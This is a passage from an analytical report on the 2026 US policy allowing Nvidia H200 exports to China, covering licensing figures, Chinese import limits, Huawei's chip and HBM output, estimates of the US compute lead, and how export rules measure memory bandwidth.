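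IFP's figure doesn't depend on this. Nvidia also compared an H200 with a B200, an earlier Blackwell chip. The comparison was at 8 bits and 20 tokens a second per user, without a large group of linked chips. The B200 was 4.3 times as fast, the same as IFP's figure after the first two corrections.

Dividing by 2.5 to adjust for price is the least certain step. IFP's own rental prices are $35.40 for a server of eight B200s and $22.58 for eight H200s, a ratio of 1.6. Dividing by 1.6 instead would give Blackwell an advantage of about 2.7 times per dollar. The correct divisor may lie between the two, because Blackwells sold in groups of 72 come with extra equipment and may cost more per chip than those in ordinary servers.

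#### Where a larger advantage remains

The comparison also depends on how fast each copy has to run. When each user gets only four tokens a second, Nvidia's advantage falls from 30-fold to fivefold. After correcting for arithmetic and price, the two chips are equal per dollar. But four tokens a second is about a tenth of the speed that Zhu and colleagues recorded for coding agents, and a research agent that slow would take weeks to do work that faster agents finish in days.

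At the other extreme, industry experts who spoke to IFP expected the H200 to be 2.5 to 5 times worse per dollar than Blackwells for large mixture-of-experts models running at commercial speeds. They put those speeds at 70 to more than 200 tokens a second for the best such models. At the 30 to 60 tokens a second that Epoch AI measured, the H200's slower links should matter less. Chinese laboratories mostly build large mixture-of-experts models, so their H200s would probably be at some disadvantage to Blackwells, though perhaps less than fivefold.

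Performance per dollar is the right measure only if buyers can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. When governments limit the number, performance per chip matters more, and by that measure the H200 is further behind. For a Chinese laboratory, though, the alternative is usually Huawei's 910C. On paper, the H200 has 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than the 910C, or 16% and 32% more per dollar.

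### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security put the December decision into effect with a January 2026 rule that moved the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It expected the change to bring about 100 more licence applications a year.

An exporter has to meet four main conditions:

- **American supply.** The exporter must certify that sales to China won't delay any American order or divert manufacturing capacity from similar or better chips for American users. This addresses the critics' worry about Blackwell production.
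- **Volume.** Total shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- **Customers.** The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers and keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips over a network. The exporter must list remote users with ties to China, Russia, Iran or five other places.
- **Testing.** An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment in the United States to confirm that the chips are what the exporter says they are.

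The customer conditions deal with who uses the chips. A company such as ByteDance running its own research agents on its own licensed H200s would be an authorised user.

The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS still presumes it will refuse both shipments to China from other countries and sales to Chinese companies' data centres abroad. A Chinese company could therefore get case-by-case review for H200s in Shanghai but not in Malaysia.

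#### How the government collects 25%

The same restriction helps the government collect its money. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States for testing before exporting them to China. On 14 January, the government imposed a 25% duty on imports of such chips, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government chose an import duty.

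#### How many chips the cap allows

Estimates of the cap range from 890,000 to 1 million H200s. They imply that Nvidia had shipped 1.8 to 2 million H200s to American users, which seems high because IFP estimates that Nvidia made about 2.7 million H100s and H200s combined for the whole world in 2024 and 2025. The true cap may therefore be lower.

The cap rises only if Americans buy more H200s, and by 2026 they were mostly buying Blackwells. It also applies to each product separately, so AMD's MI325X has its own cap. Unlike the compromise Moolenaar suggested in 2025, the cap does not limit China's total computing power.

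Another possible compromise is to release older chips slowly, which would keep Chinese companies interested in Nvidia's products while limiting how much computing power they could add in any year. The January rule limits the total but leaves the pace to licensing officials.

### From licences to deliveries

BIS approved licences quickly. Kessler pressed staff to speed them up, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a legal power to release normally confidential licensing records. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million chips, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's announcement, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

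The records cover December 2025 to May 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists many of the buyers:

| Buyer | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance and a subsidiary | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent and a subsidiary | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | |
| Baidu | 43,000 | |
| BYD | 4,000 | |
| DiDi | | 75,000 |
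| Kuaishou | | 75,000 |

These licences cover 272,000 Nvidia chips and 300,000 AMD chips, and other approvals cover about 307,000 more. Even if all of those 307,000 were Nvidia chips, Nvidia's total would be about 579,000, well below most estimates of the cap. The committee objected that the buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the US Department of War lists as Chinese military companies.

All these entries were labelled "Approved, not shipped". On 14 July, Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). He called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

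#### The first deliveries

ByteDance and Tencent received H200s in August, after China began granting import licences case by case. China required most of the chips to stay outside the mainland, as James reported. They went to Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, while China treats it as a separate customs territory. An H200 can therefore enter Hong Kong with a US licence, but it needs Chinese approval to enter the mainland. If Hong Kong had enough electricity to run the chips, mainland companies could use them there over a network.

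In early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to two unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story. At IFP's figure of 10.2 kilowatts for a server of eight, running them all would take up to 765 megawatts, excluding cooling, which is about the output of a large power station. Several big Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and small numbers had reached the mainland through intermediaries.

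The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China between late July and 25 October, which is about 70,000 to 95,000 chips at $25,000 to $35,000 each. Sales before late July were minimal. Nvidia may still have owned many of the chips in Hong Kong, some may have come through other sellers, or the sources may have been wrong. Nvidia's sales figure is the better guide to what Chinese customers had bought.

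| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Requested, Nvidia and AMD together | 3.4 million |
| Approved by the US government, Nvidia and AMD together | more than 879,000 |
| Total that China was reportedly willing to approve, H200s only | fewer than 200,000 |
| Sold by Nvidia under licence, August to October 2026 | about 70,000 to 95,000 |
| Received by several large internet companies | about 10,000 each |

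#### Nvidia's halt

Reuters reported that on 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China". Kress, previously the finance chief, had taken over after Huang resigned the week before. Nvidia's sales forecast included no further licensed Hopper sales.

Nvidia's November forecast of no revenue from AI chips in Chinese data centres would mean little on its own, because the company had assumed the same in August and then sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter. Unlike in August, however, shipments had stopped by November.

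Kress didn't explain the decision or say whether it was permanent. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle. China's import restrictions would be reason enough to stop, since Nvidia gains little by sending more chips to a warehouse in Hong Kong. Pressure in Washington may also have contributed. Mast released the licensing records two days later, the same day BIS restricted large rentals of chips abroad.

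The halt cost Nvidia little, because the $2.4 billion was about 2% of the revenue it had forecast for the quarter. The amount was still 40 times what Nvidia earned from licensed H20 sales in 2025. A 25% duty on all of it would have brought the US government $600 million, compared with $9 million from its share of the H20 sales.

### The debate inside China

Chinese technology companies wanted the H200 more than their government wanted to allow it. IFP had expected large purchases, even though China had restricted the H20, because no Chinese chip matched the H200. It was right about the companies' demand. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier.

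The Chinese government was more worried about relying on American technology. If Chinese companies bought hundreds of thousands of H200s, they would have less reason to help Huawei improve its chips, and Washington could cut off the supply again, having already reversed its H20 policy twice in 2025. When BIS issued its January rule, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, was already saying that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*).

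By July 2026 the Chinese government was moving towards a compromise, according to AsiaOne's summary of reporting by The Information. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training. For inference, officials wanted the companies to use Chinese chips first.

The split makes sense given the weaknesses of Huawei's products. Training a large model links thousands of chips for weeks, and one fault can hold up the whole run. Inference uses smaller groups of chips, and if one group fails, the operator can send its work to another. Unreliable software therefore does less damage in inference, and Huawei still gets a large market in which to improve its software.

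Chinese companies were also looking for other American chips. In October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price of more than $35 billion. These cards are less powerful than the H200 and comply with US export rules. An order of that size suggests the companies did not think Chinese chips could meet their needs. The cards may not arrive, because China had already banned imports of a similar Nvidia card, the RTX 6000D, in 2025.

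China's restrictions weaken the claim that an American refusal helps Huawei, because the Chinese government protected Huawei's market even when the United States offered the H200. American policy could still affect some sales, since each H200 that China did let in might have replaced a Huawei sale, if Huawei had a chip available.

The policy also complicates the argument about automated researchers, because American critics of chip sales worried that Nvidia's chips would run AI agents in China, while the Chinese government wanted companies to use Huawei's chips for that and H200s for training. If companies follow this guidance, H200s will still add to China's capacity for running agents wherever they replace Chinese chips in training, because those chips can then be used for inference.

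## How much research capacity sales would add in China

The 1.3 million H20s that Chinese companies had on order in April 2025 could have run about 9.1 million copies of an automated researcher. The 890,000 H200s that the January 2026 rule may allow could run about 10.2 million. Both totals scale up the eight-chip servers in the worked example, which run a 200-billion-parameter model with a 10 GB cache per copy. Under those conditions the totals are upper bounds, because they assume every chip runs researchers all the time.

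The table adds the token output of each order, first for writing alone and then with the reading that agents do.

| | 1.3 million H20s | 890,000 H200s | H200 order relative to H20 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher copies | 9.1 million | 10.2 million | 1.1 times |
| Tokens written per second, writing only | 383 million | 351 million | 0.9 times |
| Mixture of experts, no cache misses | 317 million | 337 million | 1.1 times |
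| Mixture of experts, cache misses as recorded | 192 million | 293 million | 1.5 times |
| Dense model, cache misses as recorded | 35 million | 117 million | 3.3 times |
| Total TPP | 3.1 billion | 14.1 billion | 4.6 times |

The H200 order is 4.6 times as large as the H20 order by the measure in the export rules, but the two are much closer for running agents on the mixture-of-experts models that Chinese companies build.

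### From chips to working researchers

Real systems reach about 30% of their nominal memory bandwidth. Unless speculative decoding makes up the loss, the H20s would generate about 115 million tokens a second and the H200s about 105 million. The number of copies would stay the same, but each would generate only 10 to 13 tokens a second.

Most of the chips would also be used for work other than running automated researchers. In December 2025, the Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that training took up half or more of all AI computing. Three months later, in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), it expected inference to take up to two-thirds in 2026. Most inference serves customers. Dean forecast for *AI 2027* that a leading company would use 6% of its computing power to run researchers. At that share, the H20s would run about 550,000 researcher copies and the H200s about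 610,000.

The H20s would do the equivalent of 75,000 to 750,000 human workdays every day, assuming the token counts from METR's tasks and ignoring the compute models use to read input. The H200s would do slightly less. The estimate covers only tasks that models can already do, and people would have to direct much of the work.

The need for experiments favours the H200. Dean expects experiments to use 35% of a leading company's computing power by late 2027. If the buyers set aside that share of either order, the H200s would provide 4.6 times as much processing power for experiments as the H20s.

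Six per cent may be too high for companies such as Tencent, whose main business is serving consumers, because chips running automated researchers can't serve users at the same time. According to *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, DeepSeek could in theory serve more than 800 million users a month with 100,000 H200s. In the worked example, the same chips would run 1.15 million researcher copies. But a company can change the split at any time, so chips bought for a chatbot could run automated researchers as soon as those became good enough.

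### Estimates of the American lead

*Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), by the Institute for Progress (IFP), based its estimates on the number of chips each country would get in a year. It projected that in 2026 American companies would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s and Chinese companies the equivalent of 167,000. It assumed that three-quarters of the American chips would go to users in the United States. If the United States sold China no chips and nobody smuggled any in, the United States would get 5.17 million and China 167,000, a 31-fold American lead.

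In December, IFP replaced the figure of 31 with a range of 21 to 49. The 31 was based on TPP, a measure that uses Blackwells' 4-bit speed and so rates them about 1.5 times as high as their 8-bit speed would. Dividing by 1.5 gives 21, the lead if everyone calculates at 8 bits. For the upper figure, IFP assumed that American companies learn to use 4-bit arithmetic wherever their chips allow it. About 70% of American computing power would then become three times as fast and the rest would stay the same, so the total would grow 2.4-fold and the lead would reach 49.

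IFP gives inconsistent figures for what unrestricted H200 sales would do to this lead. In its summary, the lead falls to between 6.7 and 1.2. In the main text there are two ranges, 4.0 to 1.3 and 6.7 to 2.1, and the wording ties both of them to American companies using 4-bit arithmetic. That cannot be right, because the ranges are meant to show how much difference 4-bit arithmetic makes. IFP assumes that China could use it only on smuggled Blackwells. (Huawei's new Ascend 950 can in fact calculate at 4 bits, according to Epoch AI, so IFP's 4-bit figures somewhat overstate the American lead.)

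In IFP's smallest scenario, Chinese buyers spend what 26% of Nvidia's planned output would have cost, matching China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. That money buys about 1.8 million H200s, which have 70% of the computing power it would have bought in Blackwells. China also smuggles in some Blackwells. With these inputs, the method gives a lead of about 3.9 at 8 bits and 6.6 at 4 bits. The range of 4.0 to 1.3 must therefore be for 8-bit arithmetic, and the summary conflates the two ranges. The difference between 1.2 and 1.3 remains unexplained, but it is too small to matter.

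Even the smallest scenario involves twice as many H200s as the January rule probably allows, so the table adds smaller ones. The first row and the last two are IFP's figures. The other rows apply IFP's method and assume, as IFP did in its October report, that China smuggles 4% of American output.

| What China gets in 2026, besides its own chips | US lead, 8-bit | US lead, 4-bit where possible |
|---|---|---|
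| Nothing | 21 | 49 |
| Smuggled Blackwells | 9.8 | 11.5 |
| Smuggled Blackwells and 95,000 H200s | 9.1 | 11.1 |
| Smuggled Blackwells and 890,000 H200s | 5.6 | 8.4 |
| Unrestricted H200 sales, smallest scenario | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| Unrestricted H200 sales, largest scenario | 1.3 | 2.1 |

At 8 bits, selling the full 890,000 H200s would by itself cut the lead to about 8, somewhat lower than smuggling on this scale would. At 4 bits, the sales would cut it only to about 19, and smuggling would cut it further, because smuggled Blackwells can use the faster 4-bit arithmetic and H200s can't. Four per cent of American output is equivalent to 276,000 B300s, more than everything IFP expected China to make. The third row is close to what happened. Nvidia sold at most about 95,000 Hoppers to China under licence before it stopped, and those sales barely changed the lead.

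#### New chips and existing chips

All of these ratios cover chips made in a single year. The American lead in installed chips is much smaller. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025, about three times as many as China's 4.6 million, although the American chips are better on average. In October 2025 the Institute for Progress cited a fivefold American lead in AI supercomputing capacity.

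Installed chips matter more for running automated AI researchers than for training frontier models. Adding 890,000 H200s to the 4.6 million existing chips would increase the number of chips by 19%, and capacity by more than that.

#### China's 2026 baseline

IAPS estimates that 890,000 H200s would increase China's processing power by more than 250% over its projected 2026 baseline. That implies a baseline of at most about 356,000 H200s' worth, so it must be roughly a year's domestic production rather than all the processing power China owns. Other estimates of this production vary widely. The Institute for Progress wrote in March 2026 that a million chips would be about four times what China could make that year. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), just under a million H200s would be more than twice the year's output of comparable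 Chinese chips.

The most detailed estimate of Huawei's production is also the highest. Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* puts 2026 output at 1.5 million chips, with the combined processing power of 880,000 H100s. Its author, Somala, had argued for banning the H20 a year earlier and has since joined Epoch AI.

| Estimate | Chinese output in 2026, in H200s | Increase from 890,000 H200s |
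|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress, March 2026 | about 250,000 | about 360% |
| IAPS | up to 356,000 | over 250% |
| Institute for Security and Technology | under 500,000 | over 180% |
| Epoch AI, Huawei only | 880,000 | about 100% |

The estimates differ partly in which chips they count. Half of the chips in Epoch AI's total use slower memory than HBM, so other analysts might not consider them comparable to an H200. But if Epoch AI's total is right, the full H200 quota would double China's new computing power for the year, whereas IAPS expected the quota to more than triple it.

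### Counting memory bandwidth instead

These estimates all count processing power, which is a suitable measure for training. IAPS notes that the increase would be even greater for inference if the H200's memory is counted too. Comparing each order with Huawei's whole output for 2026, using Epoch AI's production figures, shows how much greater.

| | Processing power, as a share of Huawei's 2026 output | Memory bandwidth, as a share of Huawei's 2026 output |
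|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million H20s | 22% | 135% |
| 890,000 H200s | 101% | 111% |

The choice of measure makes little difference for the H200, but it changes the conclusion for the H20. Adding 1.3 million H20s to what Huawei makes in a year would increase total processing power modestly but more than double total memory bandwidth.

The American lead is also smaller in memory bandwidth, which matters most for decode, than in processing power. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100s' worth of processing power in 2026, about 26 times as much as Huawei. Epoch's figures imply that Nvidia will produce only about 18 times as much bandwidth. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made HBM, Nvidia's lead would be nearly 200-fold in processing power and 71-fold in bandwidth. The leads differ because Nvidia's chips have improved faster in processing than in memory.

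### Whether Huawei would have filled the gap

Huawei's three main AI chips in 2026 are the older 910C and two versions of the new Ascend 950 that share the same processor. The 950PR has cheap, slow memory and is meant for prefill, while the 950DT has HBM and is meant for work that needs more bandwidth. Epoch AI estimates how many of each Huawei will make, and the table shows the same calculation for them as for the Nvidia chips, in groups of eight.

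| Chip | Estimated 2026 output | Bandwidth per chip (TB/s) | Researcher copies | Tokens written per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | 1.6 | 7.7 million | 96 million |
| 910C | 430,000 | 3.2 | 4.4 million | 111 million |
| 950DT (96 GB) | 320,000 | 4.0 | 2.2 million | 94 million |
| Total | 1.5 million | | 14.3 million | 301 million |

On paper, Huawei's 2026 chip output can generate about 80% as many tokens as the H20s that China had on order in 2025. Huawei's 950DT matches the H20's memory size and bandwidth and has more than three times its processing power.

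Huawei's chips probably fall well short of these ceilings. In the worked example, eight 910Cs should generate about 2,060 tokens a second, compared with 1,840 for eight H100s, because the 910C has more memory. But if the 910C reaches only 60% of an H100's performance in this kind of work, as DeepSeek's researchers found in their tests, eight would generate about 1,100 tokens a second, less than half as many as eight H20s. Most of DeepSeek's output in 2025 still came from Western hardware, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*.

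Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 910Cs, against 72 chips in Nvidia's largest standard group. *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a forum post, argues that this could in principle rival Nvidia's systems for both inference and training, if everything works and cost is ignored. Large groups suit mixture-of-experts models, since each chip can hold fewer experts. But linking chips doesn't make up for how few Huawei can produce. McGuire calculated that even on very aggressive assumptions, Huawei could make fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 comparable racks.

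#### The shortage of memory

HBM limits Huawei's production more than anything else. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before the United States banned exports to China in December 2024. This stockpile explains how Huawei made about 800,000 chips in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, when BIS had expected 200,000. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Of the 1.5 million chips Huawei would make that year, only about 240,000 would use Chinese HBM. The rest would use stockpiled or smuggled HBM or, in the case of the 950PR, ordinary memory.

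CXMT, China's largest memory company, had capacity for about 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. But *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in late November. Huawei was shipping chips with its own brand of HBM but had not named the manufacturer. The 950DT is therefore the least certain line in the table, and without it Huawei's output would fall to about 207 million tokens a second.

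If the expansion goes to plan, American sales would mostly have given China capacity sooner than it could build its own. Epoch AI expects Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, to ship as much memory bandwidth in 2028 as 2.8 million H100s provide. That is about as much as the 1.3 million H20s and 890,000 H200s combined. McGuire concluded that a larger sale, of three million H200s in 2026, would give China more computing power than it could otherwise make until 2028 or 2029. That head start of two or three years would cover the period in which the AI Futures Project expects AI to take over AI research.

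Huawei's designs are also arriving sooner than American analysts assumed when they opposed the H200 sale. They expected the Ascend 960, Huawei's first chip to beat the H200, in the last quarter of 2027. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Huawei now plans to have a version ready in the first quarter of that year. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) notes that, at the event where it announced this plan, Huawei conceded that it could not make enough chips to meet demand.

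### Whether sales would have slowed Huawei

A chip sold to China adds less capacity if Huawei makes fewer chips as a result. Even in the extreme case, where each Nvidia chip displaces one 910C, China would still gain capacity. Going by the chips' specifications, the net gain would be 13% of an H20's output or 35% of an H200's. If the 910C performs at 60% of an H100 in practice, the net gains would be 53% and 65%.

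Displacement on that scale is unlikely while Huawei can sell everything it makes. Its customers have kept buying at higher prices. CNews, a Russian technology site, reported in *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026) that Chinese companies had raised the prices of new AI chips by as much as 50% in two months as memory became more expensive. Feith testified in June 2026 that executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek had called access to advanced chips the main constraint on their ambitions.

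The better argument is that H200 sales would have left Huawei with less money and experience. Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*, which cites the Financial Times. Buying 890,000 H200s at the reported Chinese price of $27,000 each would cost $24 billion, twice Huawei's expected AI chip revenue for 2026. Chinese companies might not have been able to afford both these and Huawei's chips. Competition would also have made it harder for Huawei to raise prices, leaving it less to invest in new factories and memory.

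Huawei also learns from its customers. Epoch AI describes how Nvidia improved its software by working with the companies that demanded the most from its chips, and thinks Chinese laboratories could help Huawei in the same way. This had barely begun by 2026. Chinese developers were using more domestic chips but still chose Nvidia's when they could get them, as Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* had predicted.

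Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in September that the company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). This is weak evidence that American controls helped Huawei, because the Chinese government was also keeping Nvidia's chips out. Huawei's sales lead also doesn't mean it filled the gap, since China could still be badly short of chips.

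Large sales would probably have added nearly their full capacity in the first year or two. After that, their effect on Huawei's investment and software could have offset part of the gain, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

### Chips taken from American buyers

Sales could also narrow the American lead by reducing the number of chips available in the United States. The January rule requires exporters to certify that this won't happen but gives no method for checking. The Institute for Progress proposed a method in March 2026 and reached different conclusions for chips Nvidia already had and chips it would have to make.

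It found little evidence of harm from selling existing H200s to China. Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock in late 2025, and worldwide sales of H100s and H200s had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. American buyers wanted Blackwells. But the rental price of an H200 rose during 2025 from about $3.20 an hour to $4.00, so people still wanted to use them. Some Americans might have bought H200s at the Chinese price, which was below the $30,000 to $34,000 that online sellers were asking. Large American customers could reportedly get them for as little as $17,000.

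New H200s, by contrast, need the same type of memory (HBM) as Blackwells. An H200 uses six stacks and a B200 uses eight, so if the supply is fixed, making 100,000 H200s means making 75,000 fewer B200s. The United States would then lose 1.7 times as much processing power as China gained. The loss in memory bandwidth would be 1.25 times China's gain, so the exchange is less lopsided for running automated researchers than for training them.

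The assumption that supply was fixed was nearly true in 2026. All three major HBM manufacturers had sold their production for the year, and TSMC's customers wanted three times as many of its most advanced wafers as it could make. H200s also competed with Nvidia's newer chips for manufacturing capacity. In early March, while Nvidia waited for Beijing to approve imports, it stopped making H200s and used the capacity for its next generation of chips. It restarted H200 production a few weeks later.

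By then Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s for China. It could have made at most 187,500 B200s for American buyers instead, about 2% of the processing power that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. The H200s would have given China extra processing power equal to 28% of Huawei's output for the year. Diversion does leave American companies with fewer chips, but nearly all the change in the ratio between the two countries' processing power would come from China's gain. Because China let in so few H200s, some of this production may have reduced the American supply without giving Chinese laboratories any more chips.

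### Whether efficiency makes up for fewer chips

Chinese laboratories might need fewer chips if they use them better. Somala's example, in which China runs twice as much inference as the United States on a fifteenth of the hardware, depends entirely on how much of a 30-fold efficiency advantage China can keep:

- If American companies adopt none of the methods, China has 30 ÷ 15, or 2, times the American capacity.
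- If they adopt enough to leave China only twice as efficient, it has 2 ÷ 15, or 13%, of the American capacity.
- If they adopt all of them, it has 1 ÷ 15, or 7%.

China would need a lasting 15-fold lead in efficiency to catch up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines three ways that laboratories with a tenth of their rivals' computing power might make up the difference, and concludes that they probably can't.

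Chinese laboratories could try to make up for scarce computing by inventing better methods faster. Scarcity pushes them to economise, and DeepSeek's compressed caches are an example. But finding new methods takes experiments, which account for most of what AI companies spend on computing. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

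Another is to copy other laboratories. Several produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, some with several times less computing power. But American and Chinese laboratories can copy each other, and those that publish their methods and models are easier to copy. Chinese companies mostly publish theirs and American ones mostly don't, so copying may help the Americans more.

The third is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one. Epoch AI guesses that this makes training several times more efficient, though less than ten times. Distillation can also reduce the hardware needed to run each copy. DeepSeek distilled R1, which has 671 billion parameters, into a model with 32 billion. Scores fell only from 79.8% to 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 71.5% to 62.1% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. At 8 bits per parameter,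 the smaller model would leave more than seven times as much memory for caches as R1 on a server of eight H20s. A version with 7 billion parameters did much worse, scoring 55.5% on AIME and 49.1% on GPQA. American companies can distil their own models too, and they have better ones to start from.

Efficiency can vary greatly even on identical hardware. Epoch AI cites tests in which one free software package produced nearly five times as many tokens as another on the same Nvidia chips. Anyone can close such a gap by switching software, though observers could easily mistake it for a national advantage.

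Even a lasting Chinese lead in efficiency would not make chip sales harmless. Efficiency multiplies what each chip can do, so a laboratory that runs twice as many copies on each H20 also gains twice as much from buying another. For this reason, Somala used the example to argue for restricting inference chips.

Automated research could also change how long any such lead lasts. Epoch AI says that companies with more computing power can run more of the best models to speed up their research. In April 2026 it thought the benefit was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected it to grow within a few years. If it does, the laboratories with the most chips would also find new efficiencies fastest.

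## Whether rules built around training power miss inference

Until January 2026, no published US export rule limited how fast an AI chip's memory could be. The 2022 and 2023 rules measured processing power, which determines how fast a chip can train models, so they didn't cover the H20's main strength, its fast memory. BIS began to control memory bandwidth in April 2025, but only through letters to chip companies.

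| Measure | What BIS counts | Includes the chip's memory? | Effect on the H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 rule | TPP and speed of links to other chips | No | None |
| October 2023 rule | TPP and performance density | No | None |
| December 2024 rule | HBM sold separately | No | None |
| April 2025 letters | Memory bandwidth and speed of links | Yes | Licence needed for China |
| January 2026 rule | TPP and memory bandwidth | Yes | Below both ceilings |
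| November 2026 rule | Total TPP that a data centre provides to Chinese companies | No | None |

### The limits of 2022 and 2023

Both criteria in the October 2022 rule, processing power and the speed of links between chips, suit training. Fast links matter because thousands of chips have to exchange results throughout a training run. Copies of an automated researcher can run on much smaller groups of chips. In the earlier example, each server of eight chips runs its copies independently.

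The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did consider that chips would be used to run models. In its October 2023 rule, it wrote that China sought advanced chips for "the development and deployment" of AI models that would strengthen its military. But the new limits, on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, still measured only processing.

The limit on performance density stops manufacturers from avoiding the TPP limit by splitting a chip into smaller ones. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832 and an area of about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 19.4. If Nvidia cut it into seven equal pieces, each would have a TPP of about 2,260, below the 2,400 limit. But each piece would also have a seventh of the area, so its density would still be 19.4, far above the 3.2 allowed for a chip with that TPP.

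The H20 passes narrowly, with a density of 2.9, because Nvidia kept the full-size processor when it cut the processing power. If the chip had been 1.4% faster, its TPP would have reached 2,400, where the density limit drops to 1.6. If the processor had been smaller than 740 square millimetres with the same TPP, its density would have exceeded the 3.2 limit.

Intel seems to have aimed for a similar TPP with the Chinese versions of its Gaudi 3 chip. TechNode (2024) reported that they might have to lose about 92% of their AI performance, and attributed this to a TPP limit of 4,800. But the full Gaudi 3 performs 1,835 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so a cut of 84% would have brought it under 4,800. A cut of 92% gives a TPP of about 2,350, almost the same as the H20's.

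Neither measure counts memory, so the 141 GB version of the H20 scores the same as the 96 GB original, even though a server with eight of the 141 GB chips runs 92 copies of an automated researcher and one with eight of the originals runs 56.

### The exception for packaged HBM

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) itself. The rule covers HBM sold separately, which Huawei needs for its own chips, but not HBM already packaged with a processor. The exception makes sense if the aim is to slow Huawei down because, as IFP points out, nobody can remove packaged memory and attach it to a Chinese processor.

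For running models, though, the memory is just as useful if it stays in the H20. If the H20's 96 GB consists of six 16 GB stacks, the 1.3 million H20s on order in April 2025 contained 7.8 million stacks. That is more than half of the 13 million that Chinese companies had stockpiled before the ban.

### What the April 2025 letter covered

The letter that stopped H20 sales did mention memory bandwidth. In a securities filing, Nvidia (2025) said it needed a licence for the H20 and for any other chip with the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The requirement applied to exports to China and other countries under US arms embargoes, and to companies based in those countries. AMD's MI308 also needed a licence, according to Fortune (2025).

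Intel gave its Chinese customers exact figures, which the Financial Times obtained. According to The Sun Malaysia's *Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients* and TrendForce's *Intel Reportedly Faces New U.S. AI Chip Crackdown on China* (2025), a chip needed a licence if it reached any of these limits:

- 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth
- 1,100 GB/s of input and output bandwidth, which includes links to other chips
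- 1,700 GB/s for the two combined

The H20 has 4,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth, nearly three times the limit. Its links to other chips run at 900 GB/s, which alone would not have required a licence. So the H20 needed a licence because of its memory bandwidth, the feature that makes it good at inference, even though the government's stated concern was supercomputers.

Such a letter binds only the company that receives it, and the government can change its terms without publishing them. After Nvidia disclosed the letter, IFP still wanted a published rule on inference chips.

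### Two proposed repairs

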